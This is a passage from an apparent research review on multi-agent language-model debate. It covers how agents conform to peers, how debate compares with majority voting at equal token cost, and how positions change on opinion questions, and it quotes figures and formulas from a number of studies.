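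The 960 conforming changes improved accuracy only slightly. In 349 the agent went from wrong to right, in 295 from right to wrong, and in 316 from one wrong answer to another, for a net gain of 54 right answers. The 487 changes that needed the peers' reasoning gained 146 right answers and lost 166, a net loss of 20. When agents reconsidered alone, they gained 727 right answers and lost 452, a much larger net gain of 275. Peers corrected so few errors partly because they often didn't have the right answer themselves. Of the 1,811 agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 891 had no peer with the right one.

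### From individual answers to the group's vote

Peers did raise the accuracy of individual agents on the contested questions, but a vote of the five agents gained nothing from it:

| What agents saw before answering again | Individual accuracy, contested questions | Vote accuracy, all 4,900 questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second answer | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| No peers | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
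| Peers' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

(A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.)

Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the peers' reasoning produced about 190 more right answers from individual agents. The vote went from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107. A corrected answer changes the vote only if it changes which answer has the majority. Suppose that three of five agents are right on one question and the other two join them. The group gains two right answers, but the vote was already right. On another question, three agents are again right, but one switches to the other two's wrong answer. The group loses one right answer, and the vote becomes wrong. Across the two questions, individual accuracy has risen and the vote's accuracy has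 fallen.

The exact tie at 77.35% is partly luck, since the data are compatible with a difference of about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. The difference in token use is clearer. Full debate used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone, but both totals include the agents' first answers. Counting only the second round, debate used about 3.6 times as many.

GPT-4o's rates can't be generalized to all language models, because other models behave very differently. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its contested answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.8%, when it could see its peers' choices, so the peers seem to have had a steadying effect. Among agents that kept their answers when alone, about 22% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39% of those running Qwen3-Plus conformed to their peers. These conforming changes produced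 about as many corrections as new errors, with 40 corrections and 39 errors for DeepSeek and 39 corrections and 37 errors for Qwen.

The models also differed in how often their copies disagreed in the first place. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on 141 of the 4,900 questions, and copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, disagreed on only 67. Hao and colleagues dropped Llama from the study because it produced too few disagreements to examine.

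### What makes an agent follow its peers

The number of peers who hold an answer strongly affects whether an agent adopts it, but the effect isn't proportional. Hao and colleagues chose 250 contested questions on which a GPT-4o agent was wrong and had kept its answer when alone. They then showed the agent four peer answers that they had written themselves. The agent went on to answer correctly 5.6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were.

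In Choi and colleagues' counting model, each extra right answer raises the agent's chance of being right by the same amount. The actual increases were 8, 47 and 28 percentage points, with the largest when the wrong answer lost its majority. This fits models, such as Okawa's, in which a majority has more than proportional influence. But the agent also chose the right answer 61% of the time when right and wrong peers were evenly balanced, so its choice depended on more than the number of peers on each side.

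The ordinary debates show a similar asymmetry. When three of an agent's four peers agreed with it and one dissented, a right agent switched to the dissenter's wrong answer in 6.3% of cases, while a wrong agent switched to the dissenter's right answer in 18.9%. El and colleagues found the same advantage for neighbours that were right. Showing agents their peers' reasoning didn't widen the gap, as the figures were then 6.5% and 14.8%. Reasoning mattered most when all four peers disagreed with an agent. Right agents in this position gave up their answer in 68% of cases after seeing the other answers and in 96% after reading the arguments, although there were only 98 such cases.

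Wrong agents may switch more readily because they were less sure at the start. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, tested the role of confidence. They recorded the probability that an agent gave to each option, then showed it a single peer whose answer they had chosen using those probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, agents changed their answer 51% of the time when the peer named their second choice, 31% when the peer's answer was drawn at random from the agent's probabilities, and 25% when the peer named the option they considered least likely. When the peer agreed with them, they changed 3% of the time. On ARC-Challenge, a much easier set of science questions, agents changed their answer only 9% of the time even when the peer named their second choice.

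Agents changed their answers most often when they had given a low probability to their own answer and a high one to the peer's. Cho and colleagues call this second probability "perceived confidence", but it measures how plausible the agent already found the peer's answer, and the peer never expressed any confidence. Much of the apparent peer influence therefore comes from doubts the agent already had. Doubt can't explain all of it, since agents on MMLU-Pro still switched a quarter of the time when the peer gave the answer they found least plausible. Switching to their second choice also lowered agents' accuracy on the factual tests, as expected if a model's first choice is right more often than its second.

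The description of the peer also affected how often agents changed their answer. On GPQA-Diamond, when a peer gave the agent's second-choice answer, agents changed theirs 72% of the time if the prompt presented the peer as an expert in the question's field, and 46% if it presented an expert in another field. With several peers, agents mostly followed the larger side when the prompt gave a count or a percentage. When it listed the peers by name, agents tended to keep their answer once three or more peers were on their side, however many were on the other. Agents changed their answer most often when the prompt included reasons, and they also changed more often when it listed the opposing peers first.

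A reason doesn't have to be correct to have this effect. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus all adopted a wrong answer more often when it came with a plausible explanation written for that question than with generic text. They tested this on cases where GPT-4o had seemed likely to yield, so the rates don't describe ordinary debates. Still, the finding suggests that one articulate participant who is wrong can mislead others who were right.

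Telling agents to be more independent has not solved the problem. Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the 20% of agents that seemed most likely to follow a peer. These agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and their accuracy didn't detectably change. The instruction helped when the researchers used the answer key to give it only to agents that were already right, but in practice nobody knows which agents those are.

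### Weaker peers, more rounds and larger groups

Groups used in practice often combine models of unequal ability. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten different groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest on its own and Mistral-7B the weakest. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers repeated this with five different samples. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

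On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, debate lowered the vote's accuracy in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On MMLU, an easier forerunner of MMLU-Pro, it lowered accuracy in seven groups and raised it in three. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, six groups improved. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but the decline in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for the fact that the groups share some members.

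The effect of a weak member is clearest in the groups built around Llama. Three Llama agents lost 4.4 points through debate on CommonsenseQA, 3.8 on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K. When Mistral replaced one of them, the losses grew to 8.0, 8.2 and 6.8 points. These losses are relative to a vote of the same three agents, so they come from the discussion and not simply from a worse voter. A strong majority reduced the losses but did not prevent them. Two GPT-4o-mini agents with one Mistral agent still lost about two points on CommonsenseQA and MMLU.

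Across these debates, agents went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it, and some that had kept a right answer through the first round gave it up in the second. Wynn and colleagues promised the agents a payoff for each correct answer, but this didn't reliably reduce the losses. The balance of gains and losses was worse than Hao and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Smaller models and an extra round may both have contributed. It's also unclear how many right answers the agents would have lost anyway, because the experiment had no control without peers.

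Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) included that control and added another in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran groups of ten identical agents for three rounds on GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with larger and less familiar ones, and on difficult university subjects from MMLU. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In the second condition, each agent read its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, and in the third, each reconsidered its answer alone. A vote decided the group's answer. The table gives the accuracy after the last round.

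| Model | Test | One agent, one answer | Debate | Irrelevant messages | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard MMLU | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Hard MMLU | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
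| Llama 3.1-8B | Hard MMLU | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Reconsidering alone beat debate in all six comparisons, though the two Llama differences are small enough to be chance. In the first row, debate more than doubled the accuracy of a single Qwen agent, and a study without controls could easily have credited the gain to debate. But the other two conditions also more than doubled accuracy, and agents did better after reading messages about a different problem than after reading messages about their own. The irrelevant messages contained sound arithmetic, which may have helped a little. The debates also used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens as reconsidering alone.

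In these groups, higher agreement went with lower accuracy. On the hard MMLU subjects, 90% of Qwen's agents gave the same answer after debate, compared with 82% after reconsidering alone, but the debating groups were six percentage points less accurate.

Ministral's fall to 20.7%, the most striking figure in the table, probably resulted from replies being cut off rather than from peer pressure. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited replies on GSM-Hard to 350 tokens. Under debate, Ministral produced 3,384 tokens per problem. Judging by the size of the prompts, this total covers one round of ten agents, or about 338 tokens each. With an average so close to the limit, many replies must have been cut off, perhaps before the agent had stated its answer. On the MMLU subjects, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, Ministral lost only about three points.

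They also report that groups often discarded right answers. In Llama's debates on the MMLU subjects, at least one agent was right on 69% of questions, but the vote was right on 45%. This gap exaggerates what the groups knew, because ten agents guessing at random on a question with four options would include at least one right answer 94% of the time.

### Debate and voting at equal cost

A fair test of debate has to ask what else the same computation could have bought. The usual rival is a majority vote over independent answers from the same model, which the literature calls self-consistency. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from communication. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that several agents would pass on from that material. Since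 M is produced from C, it can't contain information about Y that C lacks:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A single agent that made the best possible use of C would therefore do at least as well as any group working from M. Real models fall short of this ideal because they overlook information in C, which a peer can point out. The inequality also doesn't cover a group whose members have different documents or different training, because their messages can carry information missing from C.

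Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, worked out the cost of reading peers when an agent has a fixed number of tokens for reading and thinking together. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, fixed instructions take c and each peer's message takes m, an agent in a group of n has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1) m

tokens left in which to reason. In their experiments c was 64, m was 320, and q averaged 128 on school mathematics. In a window of 1,200 tokens, an agent that reads no peers has 1,008 tokens to think with. An agent in a group of three has 368, and one in a group of four has 48. According to the curve that they fitted for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy is about 87% with 1,008 tokens, 81% with 368 and close to zero with 48, because a typical solution takes around 260.

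One study compared debate with voting in 980 combinations of model, test, context window and group size, using five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the combinations. Voting was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. The size of the context window explains much of voting's advantage. Voting led by 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens but by less than one point at 6,000, and with Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics the two methods remained level up to 32,000. The result is a strong argument against debate when the window is small, but with larger windows the two methods perform about equally well.

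Many systems give each agent its own context. If peers' messages then don't reduce an agent's room to reason, the theory of Nguyen and colleagues no longer predicts that large groups will collapse. They cite an experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) in which agents had separate contexts and debate outperformed voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), a matched comparison on models with downloadable weights, also puts debate slightly ahead on average, though many gains and losses cancelled out.

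In the broadest comparison of debate with voting, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models from eleven developers. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the alternative was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Averaged over four tests, a single agent scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate and the vote differed clearly only on CommonsenseQA, where the vote scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%. Matching the number of answers favors debate, which used 3.4 times as many tokens because its agents had to reread one another's answers.

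Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that had put debate at a disadvantage. The software running the models had cut off transcripts that were too long for it, without warning. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before they fixed this, and the two were about equal afterwards. Other studies in which debate loses by a point or two may have the same error if nobody checked for it.

### Where discussion helps

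Debate improves on one agent's single answer. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, it added 3.3 points on school mathematics, 5.7 on CommonsenseQA and 6.6 on MMLU. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed groups, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after agents read each other's first answers, then stayed level through the fifth round. Users of debate can therefore stop early and avoid most of the computation.

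The rule for ending a discussion can affect the result as much as the discussion itself. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven such rules in groups of three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert personas. Under the consensus rules, agents worked on a shared solution until enough of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on the proposed solutions. Consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher than voting on three knowledge tests. On MMLU-Pro it reached 36.0%, against 31.1% for voting and 32.2% for a single agent reasoning step by step. Voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher than consensus on three reasoning tests.

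Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus helps with facts because several agents have to check a statement before the group accepts it, whereas voting preserves different lines of reasoning. Consensus may also have done better on the knowledge tests because the discussions were shorter. Groups under consensus rules stopped after 1.4 rounds on average and voting groups after 3.4, and in a separate experiment on reasoning questions, accuracy tended to fall the longer agents talked. Voting's large advantage on reasoning varied between tests. It was 26.4 points on a set of murder mysteries, where the small model often failed to follow the instructions under the consensus rules, and 0.2 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. With the larger Llama 3 70B, discussion seldom beat a single agent reasoning step by step.

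The experiment shows that independence helps within a debate. It doesn't compare debate with independent voting, because both kinds of rule followed a discussion. By default, the first agent proposed a solution and the others mostly polished it. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points when every agent had to draft its own solution before reading anyone else's, and by 7.4 points when agents also stopped conversing and saw only the solutions from the previous round. Agents were also too agreeable for one of the voting rules to work well. When they could approve as many solutions as they liked, they tended to approve them all, and 59% of those discussions ended without a decision.

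Mixing models is the most common proposal for making debate work, since different models are less likely to share an error. Ferreira and colleagues found that when the majority was wrong after the first round, mixed groups corrected it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for groups of identical agents. Yet debates in 80 mixed groups of three averaged 88.4% accuracy, while a vote over nine independent answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. These findings are compatible because a vote of nine already benefits from the models' different errors, which leaves fewer wrong majorities to correct.

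Combining different models also had mixed results among the more capable models in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026). A panel of GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 finished 3.6 points above its most influential member, while a panel of GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-70B finished 5.7 points below. In the panels of these larger models, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash, the group reached a right answer that no member had given at first on about 2% of questions. A vote on first answers could not have found these. On 7% to 13% of questions, the group ended up wrong although at least one member had started with the right answer.

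Discussion should help most when an argument is easier to check than to invent, as in the cube problem. Wynn and colleagues' experiment fits this idea, since discussion improved results on school mathematics but worsened them on everyday knowledge. However, voting did far better than debate on arithmetic in Choi and colleagues' results, which doesn't fit. Hao and colleagues recommend debate mainly when something outside the conversation can verify the answer.

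None of these experiments used the most capable models of 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because, they reasoned, debate has nothing to improve when a model already answers nearly everything correctly. Newer models may also disagree too rarely for debate to change much. In Hao and colleagues' study, copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 3% of the MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. The agents discussed only the questions on which they disagreed, so even a perfect debate could have changed at most 3% of the DeepSeek group's answers. Testing debate on the strongest models would require questions hard enough to make them disagree.

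## Experiments on questions without a correct answer

On questions of opinion, researchers have no correct answer against which to judge whether a change is an improvement. They can still measure whether agents change their positions and what causes the change, but their results seem to conflict. In some experiments agents argue at length and keep their answers, while in others they readily adopt an answer they have just read.

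### Stated agreement and actual positions

In Qian's study, each agent first answered a survey question alone by choosing an option and writing a paragraph to support it. One question asked whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. The agents then replied to one another in turn. Before each reply, the program told the agent to seek common ground (friendly), told it to test every position and agree only for a substantive reason (hostile), or left the tone open (neutral). With each reply, the agent reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and restated its own option and position, but the other agents saw only the reply.

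This design gives five measures of the same debates:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement that the agent reports with the message it is answering | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| Agreement that another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, finds in the reply | Same level as the agent reported in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Change of option since the agent's previous turn | 4.1–5.2% of turns in two-agent debates |
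| Probability of the option the agent already holds, from one turn to the next | Up 3.4 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.6 for Inkling |
| Option at the end compared with the start | Same in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The instructions affected the tone of the debates but hardly changed the answers. When the tone was left open, agents reported strong agreement in 65% to 92% of replies. They reported strong disagreement in only 9 of the 7,797 replies in the whole experiment. Under hostile instructions, pairs of GPT-5.6 Terra agents mostly qualified their agreement and leaned towards disagreement in just 12% of replies. Pairs of agents from different developers leaned towards disagreement in 44% of replies, yet they switched options about as rarely as the other pairs.

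In one debate on the university question, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both started at "completely disagree". Terra, which had been instructed to be hostile, attacked two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its paragraph, but still chose "completely disagree". Someone reading the transcript could easily conclude that one agent had persuaded the other, although they had agreed on the answer from the start. A lively argument is therefore poor evidence that an agent changed its position, and readers need each agent's answers from before and after the discussion to find out.

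Agents seldom switched options partly because they often had no objection to concede to. In Qian's breakdown of the two-agent debates, after a peer leaned towards disagreement, agents switched about 22% of the time in committees from a single model or family and about 11% of the time in mixed ones. Most of these switches came from agents that reported strong agreement with the objection. They switched in all 35 or so cases in the first two kinds of committee and in 55% of 20 cases in the mixed kind. Agents that kept disagreeing switched at most 3.1% of the time. Agreement right after an objection is therefore a better sign of a real change than agreement in general.

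Qian also tested whether more opposition would lead more agents to change their answers. In 300 cases, one agent in a mixed pair was privately told to oppose the other's central conclusion. The share of challenged agents that leaned towards disagreement in their next reply rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share that changed their option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. The challenged agents could also see the challenger's original answer, so they may have had reason to discount an argument that contradicted it.

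One cause of this firmness may be that an agent's own answer stays in the text it reads. Before Qwen3.8-27B had stated an answer, it assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. By its first debate turn, with that answer in the conversation, the probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes the increase to having stated an answer, although by then the agent had also read its peer's first contribution. Later objections barely affected these probabilities, but Qwen rated the reasons in its earlier paragraph about one step lower on a seven-point scale after reading an objection than after reading filler text of the same length. Inkling's ratings hardly changed.

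### Agents with no position to defend

Agents look much easier to sway in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Choi, Kim and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the counting model, ran 2,600 debates on universal basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and equal pay. Some agents argued for a proposal and others against it. After each of three turns, a GPT-4o agent told to stay neutral chose the debater it found most persuasive. The debaters ran on larger and smaller models from the same developer, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku.

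When two debaters faced one equally capable opponent, the neutral agent sided with the pair on 63.5% of turns on average, with a range of 58% to 72% across conditions. Choi, Kim and colleagues interpret this as conformity to the majority and compare it with Asch's results. But the neutral agent had to pick one of the three debaters, and picking at random would favour the pair 67% of the time, so these figures don't show that being in the majority gave a side any extra influence. Support also rose as they increased the majority to eight against one, but random picking would produce a rise too, so this isn't clear evidence of conformity.

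The effect of the debaters' ability is more convincing. In one-against-one debates, the neutral agent preferred the larger model on 74% of turns when the larger model argued for the proposal and 60% when it argued against. A single larger model facing two smaller ones still won 66% of turns arguing for and 58% arguing against, compared with 33% expected by chance. An articulate minority can therefore prevail, though the experiment doesn't show whether it does so through better arguments or a style that GPT-4o prefers.

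The neutral agent never stated a view that it could later abandon, so it acted more like a judge than like a participant whose opinion changes. It was not entirely neutral, either. GPT-4o showed leanings on particular topics in a test before the debates, and during the debates it tended to side against the death penalty. Choi, Kim and colleagues compensated by giving each side the advantage in turn.

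They also describe a debate in which eight agents wanted to reduce elite education and their speeches grew more extreme. The moderate and extreme statements they quote come from different agents, so the example shows that the group's rhetoric escalated, but not that any member changed its position.

### Answering together or in turn

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compared two ways of organizing the same discussion. They used the 1,000 dilemmas that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from early 2025, had to decide whether the poster, the other side, both or neither was at fault, or say that they needed more information.

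In simultaneous debates, two agents each gave a verdict on a dilemma before reading the other's. If they disagreed, they exchanged explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6% of dilemmas against Gemini and 3.1% against Claude. Against GPT-4.1, Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2% of dilemmas and Claude in 28.2%. These percentages include dilemmas on which the agents agreed immediately. When the agents first disagreed, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict about 1% of the time against Gemini and 9% against Claude, while Gemini changed 89% of the time and Claude 83%.

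In sequential debates, the second agent read the first agent's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1 became highly compliant in this setup. When it followed Claude, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when neither could see the other's verdict. When Claude went second, they agreed only about 40% of the time. That is well below 66%, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to choose a different one.

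Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate inertia, an agent's tendency to repeat its last verdict, from conformity, its tendency to give a verdict that others have already given. The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of a verdict.

| Model | Own verdict in the previous round | One earlier speaker's verdict in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
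| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

Suppose an agent would choose a certain verdict 20% of the time without seeing anyone else's. If the previous speaker has just given that verdict, the probability rises to 70% for GPT-4.1 and 57% for Gemini, but stays near 20% for Claude. The fitted figure for Claude averages over all its partners, which may be why it doesn't show Claude's movement away from GPT-4.1.

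When all three models debated in sequence, they reached consensus on nearly every dilemma, but the verdict could depend on the speaking order. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, the panels cleared the author in more than 70% of cases, in line with GPT-4.1's usual leniency. Having Claude speak second removed the effect. Someone who saw only one of these orders would see consensus on nearly every dilemma and no sign that another order would have changed some of the verdicts.

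Frequent changes of verdict didn't guarantee agreement either. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models that consensus was as important as correctness, all of them changed their verdicts more often in simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 most of all, but they didn't reach consensus more often. Agents that revise at the same time can swap verdicts and still disagree. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas but still failed to reach consensus in 28% to 31%.

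The explanations tended to converge along with the verdicts. A separate model identified up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the agents' values grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached consensus. The arguments may have persuaded the agents, but an agent that adopted a verdict for any other reason would also have to justify it, and would probably cite similar values.

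### Why the results differ

Put side by side, the experiments differ in what agents had written before they read a peer:

| Experiment | Had the agent already answered? | What counted as movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian | Yes | A new option | 4–5% of all turns; about 11–22% after an objection |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen, simultaneous | Yes | A new verdict, among dilemmas with initial disagreement | GPT-4.1 1–9%, Gemini 71–89%, Claude 73–83% |
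| Sachdeva and van Nuenen, second speaker in a sequence | No | The same verdict as the first speaker | GPT-4.1 and Gemini about 90%, Claude about 40% after GPT-4.1 |
| Choi, Kim and colleagues | No | Choice of the most persuasive debater | Larger model's side chosen on 58–74% of turns |

Newer models might be firmer, but a change of generation isn't needed to explain the difference, because GPT-4.1 was at least as firm as Qian's agents in one protocol and very compliant in the other. Qian's models were from 2026 and reasoned before replying, while the others dated from 2025 or earlier and mostly didn't. None of these experiments ran an old and a new model under identical rules, which would show how much generation matters.

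Taking turns doesn't by itself make agents compliant, since Qian's agents also spoke in sequence. But those agents had all answered alone first, whereas GPT-4.1 followed Claude most closely when it hadn't already given its own verdict. An agent that forms its first opinion after reading another's has no earlier position to defend, and neither does the neutral agent in Choi, Kim and colleagues' debates.

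This explanation doesn't fit every model, because an earlier answer anchors some models much more than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up most of its contested verdicts in simultaneous debates, even though it had already stated them. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested separately, kept to its own verdicts about as firmly as GPT-4.1 but tended to avoid a verdict that another agent had just given. Some of the changes might also have happened without a peer, as Hao and colleagues found with their no-peer control. Still, asking every agent for a private answer first takes little effort and gives the user a record of what the discussion changed.

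### What counts as a change of position

Some of the apparent disagreement among studies comes from their measures. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) simulates exchanges in which one agent argues and another says whether it accepts, rejects or ignores the argument. The program then moves the second agent's recorded opinion one step closer if it accepted and one step away if it rejected, so opinion change in this simulation is a measure of stated agreement. The same rule would record a great deal of persuasion in Qian's friendly debates, where agents almost never changed their answers.

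Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, measured convergence by comparing agents' final statements. Two Llama 3.2-3B agents, one playing an evidence-driven analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist, debated 362 topics from a forum where people invite others to change their views. A program converted their final statements into lists of numbers that represent meaning and calculated how similar they were, with 1 as the maximum. Similarity averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza concludes that the agents naturally seek consensus, but two statements on the same subject can score high while taking opposite sides, because they share most of their vocabulary and concerns. The agents' arguments also became less varied as the debates went on, though that doesn't necessarily mean the agents agreed more.

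A second test by Reza used two gpt-oss-20b agents instructed to be contrarian. Under a neutral moderator, the similarity of their final texts varied widely. When the moderator was told to build consensus, the final texts were more alike, although the agents reported the same confidence and mental effort as before.

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, used changes in position to judge the quality of a discussion. Their agents ran on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B or Gemini 1.5 Pro and spoke as city-planning stakeholders or political figures. They stated positions from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for up to five rounds, with instructions to stay in character while working towards a shared position. The measure of engagement is

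engagement = average of (quality of the stated reasons × size of the change in position)

The average covers all agents and all rounds after the first, and a language model scores the quality of the reasons from 0 to 1. In the debates on politics, engagement was between about 0.2 and 0.3. Because the quality score cannot exceed 1, positions must have moved by at least 0.2 points per round on average. These agents clearly moved more than Qian's, though they also had instructions to seek a shared position and a finer scale.

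Other measures record whether agents move towards the rest of the group, whether one agent dominates, and whether agreement develops gradually. The last of these is

balance = (1 − largest fall in disagreement in one round / total fall) × (1 − share of possible reversals that occurred)

where a reversal means that disagreement starts to grow after shrinking, or the other way round. A group that goes from full disagreement to consensus in a single round scores 0. One that covers the same distance in four equal steps scores 0.75.

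Pitre and colleagues then asked people which of two debates showed better deliberation. Consensus predicted their choice 51% to 57% of the time, barely better than chance. A language model acting as judge predicted it 56% to 63% of the time, and the process measures combined predicted it 70% to 75% of the time. The experiment had only 60 pairs of debates per subject, too few to rank the individual measures reliably, but it gives little support to consensus as a sign of quality.

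The process measures did well partly because the human judges were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, which are much the same qualities that the formulas represent. The results show that the formulas capture those qualities, but not that debates with high scores lead to better policies. A test on questions with known answers has a similar weakness. When the initial majority was wrong, debates with high process scores ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. But a group that starts with a wrong majority can usually recover only if its members change their answers, and the formulas reward such changes.

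By these standards, Qian's debates would score low on engagement. That would be a fault only if the agents had heard good reasons to change and ignored them. In one example, an agent switched after its peer pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which its own reasoning had missed. Qian suggests that such switches are rare because agents with the same prompt and similar knowledge have little to tell each other. Giving them different information or tools might produce more real revisions than instructing them to disagree, but the experiment didn't test this.

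### Where long conversations end up

Longer conversations can change in ways that a vote on the topic doesn't capture. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between two agents on 20 controversial topics. They told one agent to support a statement and the other to oppose it, and gave each agent reasons for its side. The main comparison covered seven models, in debates between copies of the same model (self-play) and between different models (mixed-play).

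A program turned each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic, so that the remaining differences would reflect how a model talks more than what the debate is about. When each model debated a copy of itself, the different models' messages started close together and moved apart as the debates went on, with each model tending towards its own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, after the states that a physical system settles towards. The pattern also appeared when both agents were "discussants" without assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected models returned to similar regions.

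To measure how distinct the regions are, they calculated a separation score for each model A:

S(A) = (average squared distance from A's final messages to those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance of A's final messages from their own centre)

They interpret a score above 1 as separation. All eight models for which they report scores pass, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. But this score can't fall below 1. If B is the nearest other model, and "spread" means the average squared distance from a model's own centre, the formula is equivalent to

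S(A) = 1 + (spread of B + squared distance between the two centres) / spread of A

Two models with completely overlapping regions of the same size would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The separation score therefore doesn't show that the regions are distinct. The diverging paths, the repeated runs and the models' different habits of speech are better evidence.

In mixed-play, the final messages of the two models were on average 24% closer together than in self-play. The figure varied from 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, which ended a little further apart. To see which model had moved, Ko and Geiping compared three final messages on the same topic: A's in self-play (a), B's in self-play (b), and A's when paired with B (m). The pull on A is

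pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

A value of 0 means that A did not move towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it moved the full distance in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano was the most easily moved model, with an average of 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, with 0.27. Most of Haiku's partners also moved further towards it than it moved towards them. Models also moved away from the line between the two endpoints, by about 0.8 of the distance between them, so a mixed conversation isn't just a blend of two self-play conversations.

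Some pull would appear even if the models ignored each other, because a model's final message varies from run to run. If its self-play message happens to lie unusually far from the partner's, its final message in the next run will probably lie closer, and the formula counts the difference as pull. For two models whose messages vary at random within the same region, the expected pull is 0.5. Differences in pull between models are therefore more informative than the absolute values, though they also depend on how much each model's messages vary.

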